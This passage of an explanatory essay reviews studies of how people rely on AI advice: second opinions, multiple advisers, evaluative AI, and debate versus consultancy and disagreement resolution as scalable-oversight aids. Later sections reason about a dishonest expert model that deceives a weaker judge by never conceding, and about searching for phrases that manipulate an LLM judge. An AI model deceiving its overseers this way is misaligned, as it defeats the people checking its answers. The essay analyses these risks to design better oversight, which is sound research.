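This person rejects 3 of the AI's 15 correct answers, so their under-reliance is 20%, and accepts 3 of its 5 wrong answers, so their over-reliance is 60%. Each task has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. The person is therefore right on 12 + 2 = 14 tasks. Following the AI every time would have made them right on 15, even though their over-reliance would have been 100%.

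If a is the share of tasks on which the AI is right, then

accuracy = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance)

The better an AI's advice is, the more harm it does to reject it. A method that makes people more critical of the advice can therefore worsen their decisions when the AI is good, even if it improves them when the AI is poor.

### Explanations for and against a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims and had tried to make them as deceptive as possible. Half were true. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation of whether the claim was true, or both. Another group saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other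 that it was false.

ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether that explanation was right or wrong about the claim:

| What people saw with the claim | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
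| Single explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Showing people both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. But their accuracy fell by 14 points on the claims it got right, and there were far more of those. These figures imply that people who saw both sides were right about 69% of the time overall. People with a single explanation were right 74% of the time and people with the passages 73%, although reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. With only 16 people in each group, the differences between these totals may be due to chance.

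The same model wrote both explanations and neither answered the other, so they were not a debate. Readers also could not look at the passages behind them. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for games won. The supporting explanation put him third, and the opposing one correctly put him fifth. A reader who didn't already know had no way to choose between the two numbers. If the opposing side had been able to reply with a quotation from the source, the reader would have had some evidence for choosing.

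ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given, so both explanations reached the same answer and readers could tell which side was weak. Readers mentioned this agreement in about a quarter of the reasons they gave. The model was GPT-3.5, and newer models are probably better at defending a falsehood, so readers shouldn't count on this clue.

### A second opinion without reasons

Lu and colleagues tested a simple form of conflicting advice, in which neither adviser gave reasons or responded to the other. Participants read film reviews of about 290 words and decided whether each was positive or negative. They saw the AI's answer, and some also saw another crowdworker's answer.

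The first experiment had 428 participants. The researchers varied how often the second adviser agreed with the AI. Even when the two agreed on 77% of the reviews, the second opinion made people more sceptical of the AI in general. Over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. That sounds like a good trade, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. By the formula above, the net effect is

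0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1 ≈ −1.6 points

The researchers found no significant change in accuracy, which is consistent with such a small effect. If reliance always changed by these amounts, a second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 66% of the time.

In another group, the second adviser agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that this adviser was right on about 42% of them, worse than chance. People still became less willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

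However, half of the participants finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds or less, which leaves under nine seconds per review. That is too little time to read 290 words, so many of them must have decided largely from the labels. The experiment is better evidence of how people combine bare opinions than of how they would weigh two arguments.

A second experiment, with 516 people, presented some of the same second opinions as coming from another AI. The stated source made no significant difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's advice.

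In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw the second opinion only if they asked for it. Only about a third of those who could ask did so at least once. The most encouraging result came from 31 people who asked at least once and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI. They followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who had no second adviser, and they did not reject significantly more right advice. Their accuracy was not significantly different, at 73% compared with 69%.

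This comparison doesn't show that it helps to ask for a second opinion only when in doubt, though the habit is sensible. The researchers matched people on traits such as age and education, but those who chose to ask may also have been more careful. Among everyone who had the option, under-reliance still rose and accuracy did not improve.

### Several AI advisers at once

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 crowdworkers to make 50 predictions each. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered, read the AI advice, and answered again. Each AI adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases and explained each prediction in a few sentences, but the advisers did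 not respond to one another.

People with three advisers did better than people with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and on dating (a median of 68% against 64%). On reoffending, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The gains from three advisers are modest, since copying a single adviser every time would have scored 70%. Even with three advisers, the median score on dating was below that.

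Sometimes the three advisers agreed and sometimes one dissented. The next table covers only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Switched to a right majority: all agree | Switched to a right majority: one dissents | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all agree | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
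| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A dissenter made people much less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. In these cases, their final answers were right 47% to 51% of the time when one adviser dissented and 53% to 57% when all three agreed. The comparison may make dissent look less useful than it is, because advisers probably split more often on hard cases and the researchers did not control when they split. But it gives no sign that people could tell when the dissenter was right.

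When five AI advisers split three to two, reading their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. They suggest having the advisers debate first and then showing people a summary of the arguments, but warn that a summary could hide disagreements people should see.

Replies might help where disagreement alone doesn't, because they can show why one side is wrong. The studies in which debate led to fewer harmful reversals than consultancy don't show whether replies help in this way, because they didn't compare debates with separate second opinions.

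### Discussing a decision with one AI

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) let some participants argue with an AI adviser. Participants predicted whether a university would admit each of four applicants to graduate school. In the discussion group, a participant first estimated how much each part of an application, such as the grade average, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI then showed its own estimates, and the two discussed where they differed.

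This was a real exchange, but it had no opposing adviser, and the AI did not defend a fixed position. It moved toward the participant by a formula:

new estimate = (c × AI's estimate + s × person's estimate) / (c + s)

Here c is the AI's confidence and s is the strength of the participant's argument, both from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 rated the strength on qualities such as clarity, evidence and logic. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades lower the chance of admission by 10 points, the participant estimates that they raise it by 5, and c is 0.6. The AI's estimate becomes −2.5 points after a strong argument (s = 0.6) and −6.25 after a weak one (s = 0.2).

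The rule prevents a stalemate in the conversation. It also means that a participant who argues well for a mistaken claim will pull the AI toward it, whereas a debater with an assigned side would keep objecting.

The study had 153 participants. Some discussed the applications with the AI, some saw its recommendation with an explanation, and some worked alone:

| | Discussion | Recommendation with explanation |
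|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Over-reliance | 47% | 65% |
| Under-reliance | 32% | 29% |

The differences in accuracy and over-reliance are statistically significant. People who worked alone fell between the two groups, and discussion was not significantly better than working alone.

Ma and colleagues picked applicants who were hard to judge, so the AI was right only about half the time. But it was right 80% of the time on its full set of test cases. If people had followed and rejected its advice at the same rates there, the formula for accuracy gives 65% after discussion and 64% after a recommendation, so the advantage of discussion would almost disappear. People might behave differently on easier cases, however.

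The discussion may not account for all of the gain on hard cases. People in the discussion group had to assess every part of the application before they saw the AI's view, while people in the recommendation group only had to make an overall prediction. Assessing the details first could have made the discussion group harder to sway. A comparison with people who did the same assessment and then received a plain recommendation would have shown how much the discussion added.

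### Evidence instead of a recommendation

All these methods start with an AI recommending an answer, except the explanations for and against a claim. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that decision aids should usually not recommend an answer when the stakes are high and the person has time to think. He imagines two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise.

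Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. His example is a doctor examining a patient's skin. A conventional system would name the most likely of seven conditions and explain its choice. Miller's system would set aside the unlikely ones and leave three for the doctor to explore. If the doctor asked about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system would list the colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor could then ask the same about melanoma.

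The main argument for this design is that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer, which they then accept or reject as a whole. An explanation doesn't help much because it covers only the reasons for that answer. Miller also thinks that good decision makers already form a guess and look for evidence for and against it, so a tool that supplies such evidence would suit how they think.

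A judged debate has some of the same advantages, since the person gets evidence for and against each side. But debaters choose their points to win, while Miller's system is supposed to give the evidence on each option whether or not that option is likely. His design also lets the person decide which options to examine. In a debate, the organiser has usually chosen the options beforehand, and the best one may be one that neither side defends.

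Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. His proposal also assumes that the system's evidence is sound, but a language model can mislead a doctor by inventing a symptom, even if it recommends nothing.

Tests so far have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system that lists the evidence for and against each hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations or with explanations alone. They also relied less on the AI, though under-reliance rose slightly compared with recommendations. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in people's decisions with Miller's approach. One success, in a study Miller co-wrote, and one failure are not enough to recommend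 the approach widely.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, presents evaluative AI as a good fit for medicine, law and critical infrastructure, but measurements from those fields would be more persuasive than its argument. The experiments on reoffending and graduate admissions asked members of the public to make decisions that professionals usually make. A judge or an admissions officer knows more and has more to lose from a mistake, which could make conflicting advice either more useful or less necessary.

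Miller cites one relevant study of professionals, which did not involve AI. In 2003, Rudolph observed trainee anaesthetists making a diagnosis. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it, though they may simply have been better doctors. Still, the head teacher loses nothing by writing down which masks she would buy and why, and then starting her reading with the strongest case against that choice.

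### When there is no right answer to check

Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires knowing the correct answer. The head teacher's choice has no correct answer, because it depends partly on how much she values comfort or money compared with a small reduction in risk.

Miller offers a list of what good decision support should do, based on earlier work by Yates and Potworowski. It should help people to:

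- find the options and narrow them down;
- see what could follow from each;
- judge which outcomes are likely;
- work out how the outcomes would affect the people concerned;
- trade one option off against another;
- understand how the tool works and when it fails.

Miller concedes that his own design does nothing for the effects on the people concerned.

An organiser can measure much of this list. The head teacher can write down her options and reasons before and after reading the two sides. Someone who hasn't seen the debate can then check whether the new reasons are true and whether she has found an option she had missed, such as surgical masks for staff only. She can also predict what share of pupils will still be wearing a mask after a month. This part of the decision will have a known answer, so her prediction can be given a Brier score. If several head teachers face the same choice,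 half can read the two sides in reverse order to test whether the order affects their choice.

None of these checks proves a decision was good, but each can show that it was reached in a bad way. They are more informative than asking whether the head teacher liked the advice or felt sure of her choice.

Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, people's average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 6 after they saw three advisers agree, but their accuracy did not improve. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people with any kind of help had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Miller describes research in which people became overconfident after reading explanations with no useful information.

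Satisfaction is no better as a guide. When Miller described his two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but this is weak support for his design because people don't always like the tools that help them. He reports experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, such as having them answer first. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least. A head teacher who finds a debate tiresome may therefore get more from it than one who enjoys it.

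### A proposal for debates about policy

Policy disputes combine questions of fact with choices between values, and the public can rarely check either. *LLM-judged policy debates*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, proposes letting a language model judge these disputes. Hanson argues that experts often know details that conflict with the accepted view of a policy, but that anyone who points this out is accused of political bias. Language models have most of this information too, but they tend to repeat the accepted view when asked a simple question and recognize the conflict only when someone points it out.

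The procedure would work as follows:

1. Two debaters agree on a policy claim and on a model to judge it.
2. The debaters and the model each publish a first position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
3. Each debater submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources.
4. The model replies with its own analysis and an updated position.
5. The debaters and the model repeat this exchange twice more, and the model's last position is the verdict.

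Hanson expects three rounds to be enough to move the model from the accepted view to one that follows from the expert evidence. He also suggests training the model beforehand on a standard that both debaters accept, such as economic efficiency, so that they don't also have to argue about the standard.

The proposal is a draft, and Hanson reports no trial of it. One reader objects that language models are too easy to manipulate, so the contest would become a search for "magic phrases" that move the judge. This worry is serious because debates have made some AI judges less accurate, and critics have learned to win with false objections. If a model changes its position over three rounds, the cause may be what the experts know or just how persuasively one of them writes.

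Another reader disputes that people trust language models to be neutral. All sides already accuse them of bias, the reader says, and nobody can disprove the charge by looking inside the model. The bias could come from the text the model learned from or from the rules its maker added. Publishing every analysis, as Hanson proposes, would let people check the model's stated reasons, but not whether those reasons produced the verdict.

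The standard the debaters agree on may not cover everything that matters to the decision. If both accept economic efficiency, the model may be able to determine whether a rule requiring masks in schools would save more than it costs. But a parent who objects to the rule on grounds of freedom has no reason to accept that result as an answer to the whole question. It would be safer to present the result as advice on one part of the decision and leave the rest to whoever has to make it.

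Hanson's factual premise is at least testable. Researchers could pick policies whose effects economists measured only after the model's training data ends. They could record the model's score before the debate and after each round, then have the debaters swap sides and repeat the debate in front of a fresh copy of the model. If the score moved toward the measured effect both times, the debaters would have shown the model something true. If it moved toward whichever side the stronger debater took, the score would reflect debating skill.

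## Debate compared with simpler aids

Most studies compare debate with an adviser that argues for a falsehood half the time. A head teacher choosing masks would never pick such an adviser. If she didn't run a debate, she would probably ask one good model which kind filters better, and she might then ask a second model or read one of the laboratory studies.

### The objection to assigned consultancy

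Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers should compare debate with an adviser that picks its own answer. An adviser assigned an answer at random can't use its information about which answer is right. Roger likens this kind of consultancy to a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so debate unsurprisingly tends to win. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but they concede that consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

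Roger's alternative trains the adviser, which picks an answer, argues for it, and earns more reward the more the judge believes it. After training, the user accepts the answer the adviser picks. Roger expects this to work even if the adviser is inclined to mislead, as long as true answers are easier to defend than false ones, because lying would then earn the adviser less reward.

He also describes a case in which open consultancy would beat debate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a judge rates how convincing each argument is from 0 to 100. Arguments for the true answer average 52 and arguments for the false one average 48, but individual ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20. A judge who compares one argument from each side will choose the true answer only about 56% of the time. An adviser that has learned the averages, but can't predict the random variation,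 will always argue for the true answer because arguments for it get higher ratings on average.

In a comment on Roger's post, Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study on persuasive debaters, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on whether a rival argument appears beside it. He wrote that he could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A layperson might accept either case if they heard it alone, but could accept only one in a debate. If a false case is as convincing as a true one when nobody replies, a deceptive adviser can choose the false answer every time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AI, but thought that only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

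An adviser that can choose its answer has another advantage on questions that need a long calculation, because it can calculate first and then commit to the result. An adviser assigned an answer may find that its own calculation refutes that answer.

### Why researchers assign the answer anyway

In a reply under Roger's post, a researcher who had used the 50/50 baseline wrote that it was meant to measure how much a judge learns, never as a practical way to get answers. A judge who always agrees with an adviser that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without supervising anything. When the adviser is right only half the time, that judge scores 50%, and only a judge who can tell good advice from bad does better.

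Oversight also has to work when an adviser is untrustworthy, and assigned consultancy simulates that worst case. If a surgical mask manufacturer runs a chatbot, the chatbot's good record on history questions won't reassure the head teacher much.

Both sides have a point. Assigned consultancy is a reasonable test of whether debate protects a judge from a misleading adviser, but a poor test of whether someone should hold a debate instead of asking a good model. It may also be too easy as a test of protection, because a dishonest adviser would lie only when the judge is unlikely to notice, whereas random assignment also makes the adviser defend falsehoods that the judge can easily recognise.

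In a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not a way to catch its mistakes. If a model wrongly believes that cotton filters as well as surgical material, its answer will repeat the error, and the user will have no warning.

### Two fairer tests

Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to use debate. If debate does better than open consultancy, the opponent must have helped the judge catch the adviser's real mistakes.

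In double consultancy, neither adviser answers the other, so comparing it with debate tests whether the replies matter. If debate does no better, the organiser can drop the replies and have both sides write at the same time.

Debate needs to be compared with both a single honest adviser and double consultancy. It could beat the single adviser simply because the judge sees a second case, and it could beat double consultancy while still being less accurate than one good model.

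### How reliable a single adviser has to be

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues makes it possible to estimate when a single adviser would have been as useful as a debate. They reported results separately for consultants who were right and wrong. The table shows how many judges gave the right final answer:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 121 of 135 | 69 of 140 |
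| Wrong | 62 of 83 | 17 of 90 |
| **All** | **183 of 218 (83.9%)** | **86 of 230 (37.4%)** |

If an adviser is right with probability q, the judge's expected accuracy is

0.839q + 0.374(1 − q)

After debates, judges were right 70.1% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.701 gives

q = (0.701 − 0.374) / (0.839 − 0.374) ≈ 0.70

Judges would therefore have done as well with an adviser that is right about 70% of the time as they did with the debate. Their accuracy would be about 79% with an adviser that is right 90% of the time and about 61% with one that is right half the time. Replacing the debate with a single adviser would therefore raise accuracy by about 9 points in the first case and lower it by about 9 points in the second.

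The main assumption is that judges would treat a more reliable adviser the same way. They would probably trust it more, as people tend to do when they notice that an adviser is usually right. By coincidence, this hardly changes the break-even point, because a judge who always follows an adviser that is right 70% of the time is also right 70% of the time. Greater trust matters more above that point, where always following an adviser that is right 90% of the time would raise a judge's accuracy from 79% to 90%. But if judges became more suspicious and ignored good advice, the adviser would have to be more reliable to match a debate.

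The formula also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are spread randomly over the claims, as they were in the experiment. A real adviser is more likely to be wrong about claims that also mislead the judge. When the consultant and the judge's first answer were both wrong, only 19% of judges ended up right. If all of an adviser's mistakes were of this kind and nothing else changed, the break-even point would rise to about 79%.

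On the other hand, the debate judges were more careful and practised, so 70.1% probably overstates how well debate works and makes the break-even point too high. Even if every session were independent, chance variation would make the data compatible with a break-even point anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The break-even point is about 74% for mainstream judges and 63% for sceptics, because a wrong consultant misled mainstream judges more easily.

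On well-documented subjects, many current models may be accurate enough that asking them directly works better than reading a debate. In the technology study by Carro and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the questions correctly without a debate, while people who had read a debate were right 59% of the time. Anyone who trusted that model would have done much better to ask it directly. A debate is more attractive when nobody knows how reliable the model is or whether it has a reason to mislead.

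### Experts who try to settle their disagreement

A user with two good models could also ask them to work out together which is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, 2026) tested this on expert-level multiple-choice questions from three collections. Two strong models, the experts, first answered each question separately, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one expert was right. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both of which anyone can download.

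In disagreement resolution, each expert reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every point on which they conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and identifies the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step on which the whole disagreement depends. The experts stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads their final positions and gives a verdict.

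For comparison, the experts also debated for five rounds, in which neither could change its answer. In double consultancy, each argued for its own answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. These are the average percentages of right answers:

| Experts | Unaided judge | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution | Stronger expert alone |
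|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 19.2 | 52.2 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM and Kimi | 19.9 | 46.3 | 54.6 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| **Both pairs** | **19.6** | **49.2** | **57.0** | **62.1** | **64.6** |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. Across the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question collection, it was significantly better than debate in eight and significantly worse in none. But with GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy, in which judges read separate arguments, did better than disagreement resolution. The difference came from a very hard question collection called Humanity's Last Exam, on which judges were right 57% to 58% of the time with double consultancy and 38% to 39% with disagreement resolution.

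Comparing these aids with an unaided judge overstates how much they all helped. The unaided judge had to choose from the full list of options, while the experts narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was always right. Guessing between those two would have scored 50%, so the debates were no more useful than guessing. On average, accepting the stronger expert's answer without any discussion would have scored higher than using any of the aids.

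But a user may not know which expert is stronger, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller set of questions, chosen so that each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of the 12 combinations, averaging about 59% accuracy against 42% for debate. Either expert alone would have scored about 50%, so the discussion in disagreement resolution did help the experts find the right answer, and this is the best evidence for the method.

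One puzzle in the study shows how debate can waste rounds when the experts aren't allowed to concede. The task was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to name the correct intermediate result. Claude answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6 and defended it for five rounds without producing a solution that used it. Its best attempt, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens. The judge chose Claude's answer, but an expert free to concede could have ended the dispute after one round.

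### The judge's part in a joint answer

The weaker judge added almost nothing to disagreement resolution. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method is therefore close to a multi-agent discussion followed by an approval step, and the results provide little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise stronger models.

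Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". In every case, one expert started with the right answer, so each trap means that this expert gave it up, which happened in more than a third of cases. GPT-4o was especially changeable. Of its moves, 50% were switches from a wrong answer to the right one, and 36% were switches from the right answer to a wrong one.

The experts' stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. The researchers counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75, so an expert that always says "high" gets a Brier score of 0.06 when it is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. The experts actually scored about 0.1 and 0.5. These scores suggest that they mostly expressed high confidence whether they were right or wrong, although Jiang and colleagues describe them as well calibrated when they kept or adopted the right answer.

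Whether disagreement resolution beat debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, it was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but about 3 to 4 points worse for stronger ones. A judge who can follow the arguments may learn something from an open dispute that a joint answer would leave out.

### If one expert is dishonest

The study assumes that both experts follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and disagreement resolution would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they did not test one.

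Disagreement resolution is probably more vulnerable than debate to a dishonest expert. An honest debater must keep defending the right answer, so the judge can still choose it, whereas an honest expert in disagreement resolution may concede, leaving the judge with no objection to the wrong answer. Suppose a dishonest expert never concedes but persuades the honest one to agree in 30% of disputes, and the judge decides 70% of the remaining disputes correctly. The judge would be right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all disputes, compared with 70% if the honest expert could not concede.

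When the researchers told one expert to be agreeable and validate the other's views, accuracy on 126 science questions barely changed from its usual 67.5%. But an agreeable expert differs from one that deliberately defends a falsehood and never gives in.

An organiser can reduce the danger by showing the judge both experts' original answers and the reason for any change. If the expert that first chose surgical masks switches to cotton without citing a new fact, the judge should treat the dispute as unresolved.

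### Calls and reading time

The next table shows how many calls are needed before a judge gives a verdict. Using a model as the judge adds one call, and repeating the verdict with the arguments in reverse order adds another.

| Aid | Model calls | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| One model's answer | 1 | One answer |
| Answer and one critique | 2 | An answer and an assessment of it |
| Consultancy, three rounds | 3 | Three speeches |
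| Debate, three rounds | 6 | Six speeches |
| Double consultancy, three turns each | 6 | Six speeches |
| Disagreement resolution, up to five turns | 4 to 12 | Two final positions |

Disagreement resolution can require few model calls because it stops when the experts agree. GLM and Kimi often agreed after one turn, which takes four calls including their original answers.

The model calls themselves cost little. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, each speech was limited to 800 tokens. At the prices they list, writing ten speeches of that length would cost about 10 cents with GPT-4o and Claude, and about 1 cent with GLM and Kimi. Having the models read the earlier speeches adds somewhat to the cost.

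A human judge's time costs far more. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes on average, which would cost about £3.10 per claim at the £16.93 an hour that Carro and colleagues paid their debate judges. The 448 debates would have taken about 82 hours and produced 31 more correct answers than the judges had given at the start, or one for every 2 hours and 40 minutes. That may be a good use of time for a decision that affects a whole school, but not for a minor factual dispute.

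For human judges, it therefore makes more sense to reduce reading than to reduce model calls. A single independent critique leaves less to read, and on code and puzzles it worked as well as a full debate. Roger suggests training a model to predict which side would win a debate, then using the prediction as the answer. Nobody would have to read anything, but the user would have no arguments to check.

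### Matching the aid to the situation

The 70% in this table comes from one study of COVID-19 claims, so anyone using it should first test the model on similar claims with known answers.

| Situation | Aid to try first |
|---|---|
| The decisive source is short enough to read | Read the source |
| One model is right on well over 70% of similar claims and has no reason to mislead | Ask that model and let it choose its answer |
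| A model has proposed a solution that the judge is able to check | One independent critique |
| Two trusted models disagree and the judge can't follow the subject | Disagreement resolution, with both original answers kept |
| A model has to judge hundreds of claims from the same kind of evidence | One tested model, or a vote over several of its answers |
| The judge can't see the source and an adviser may be misleading | Debate, with quotations that a program has checked |
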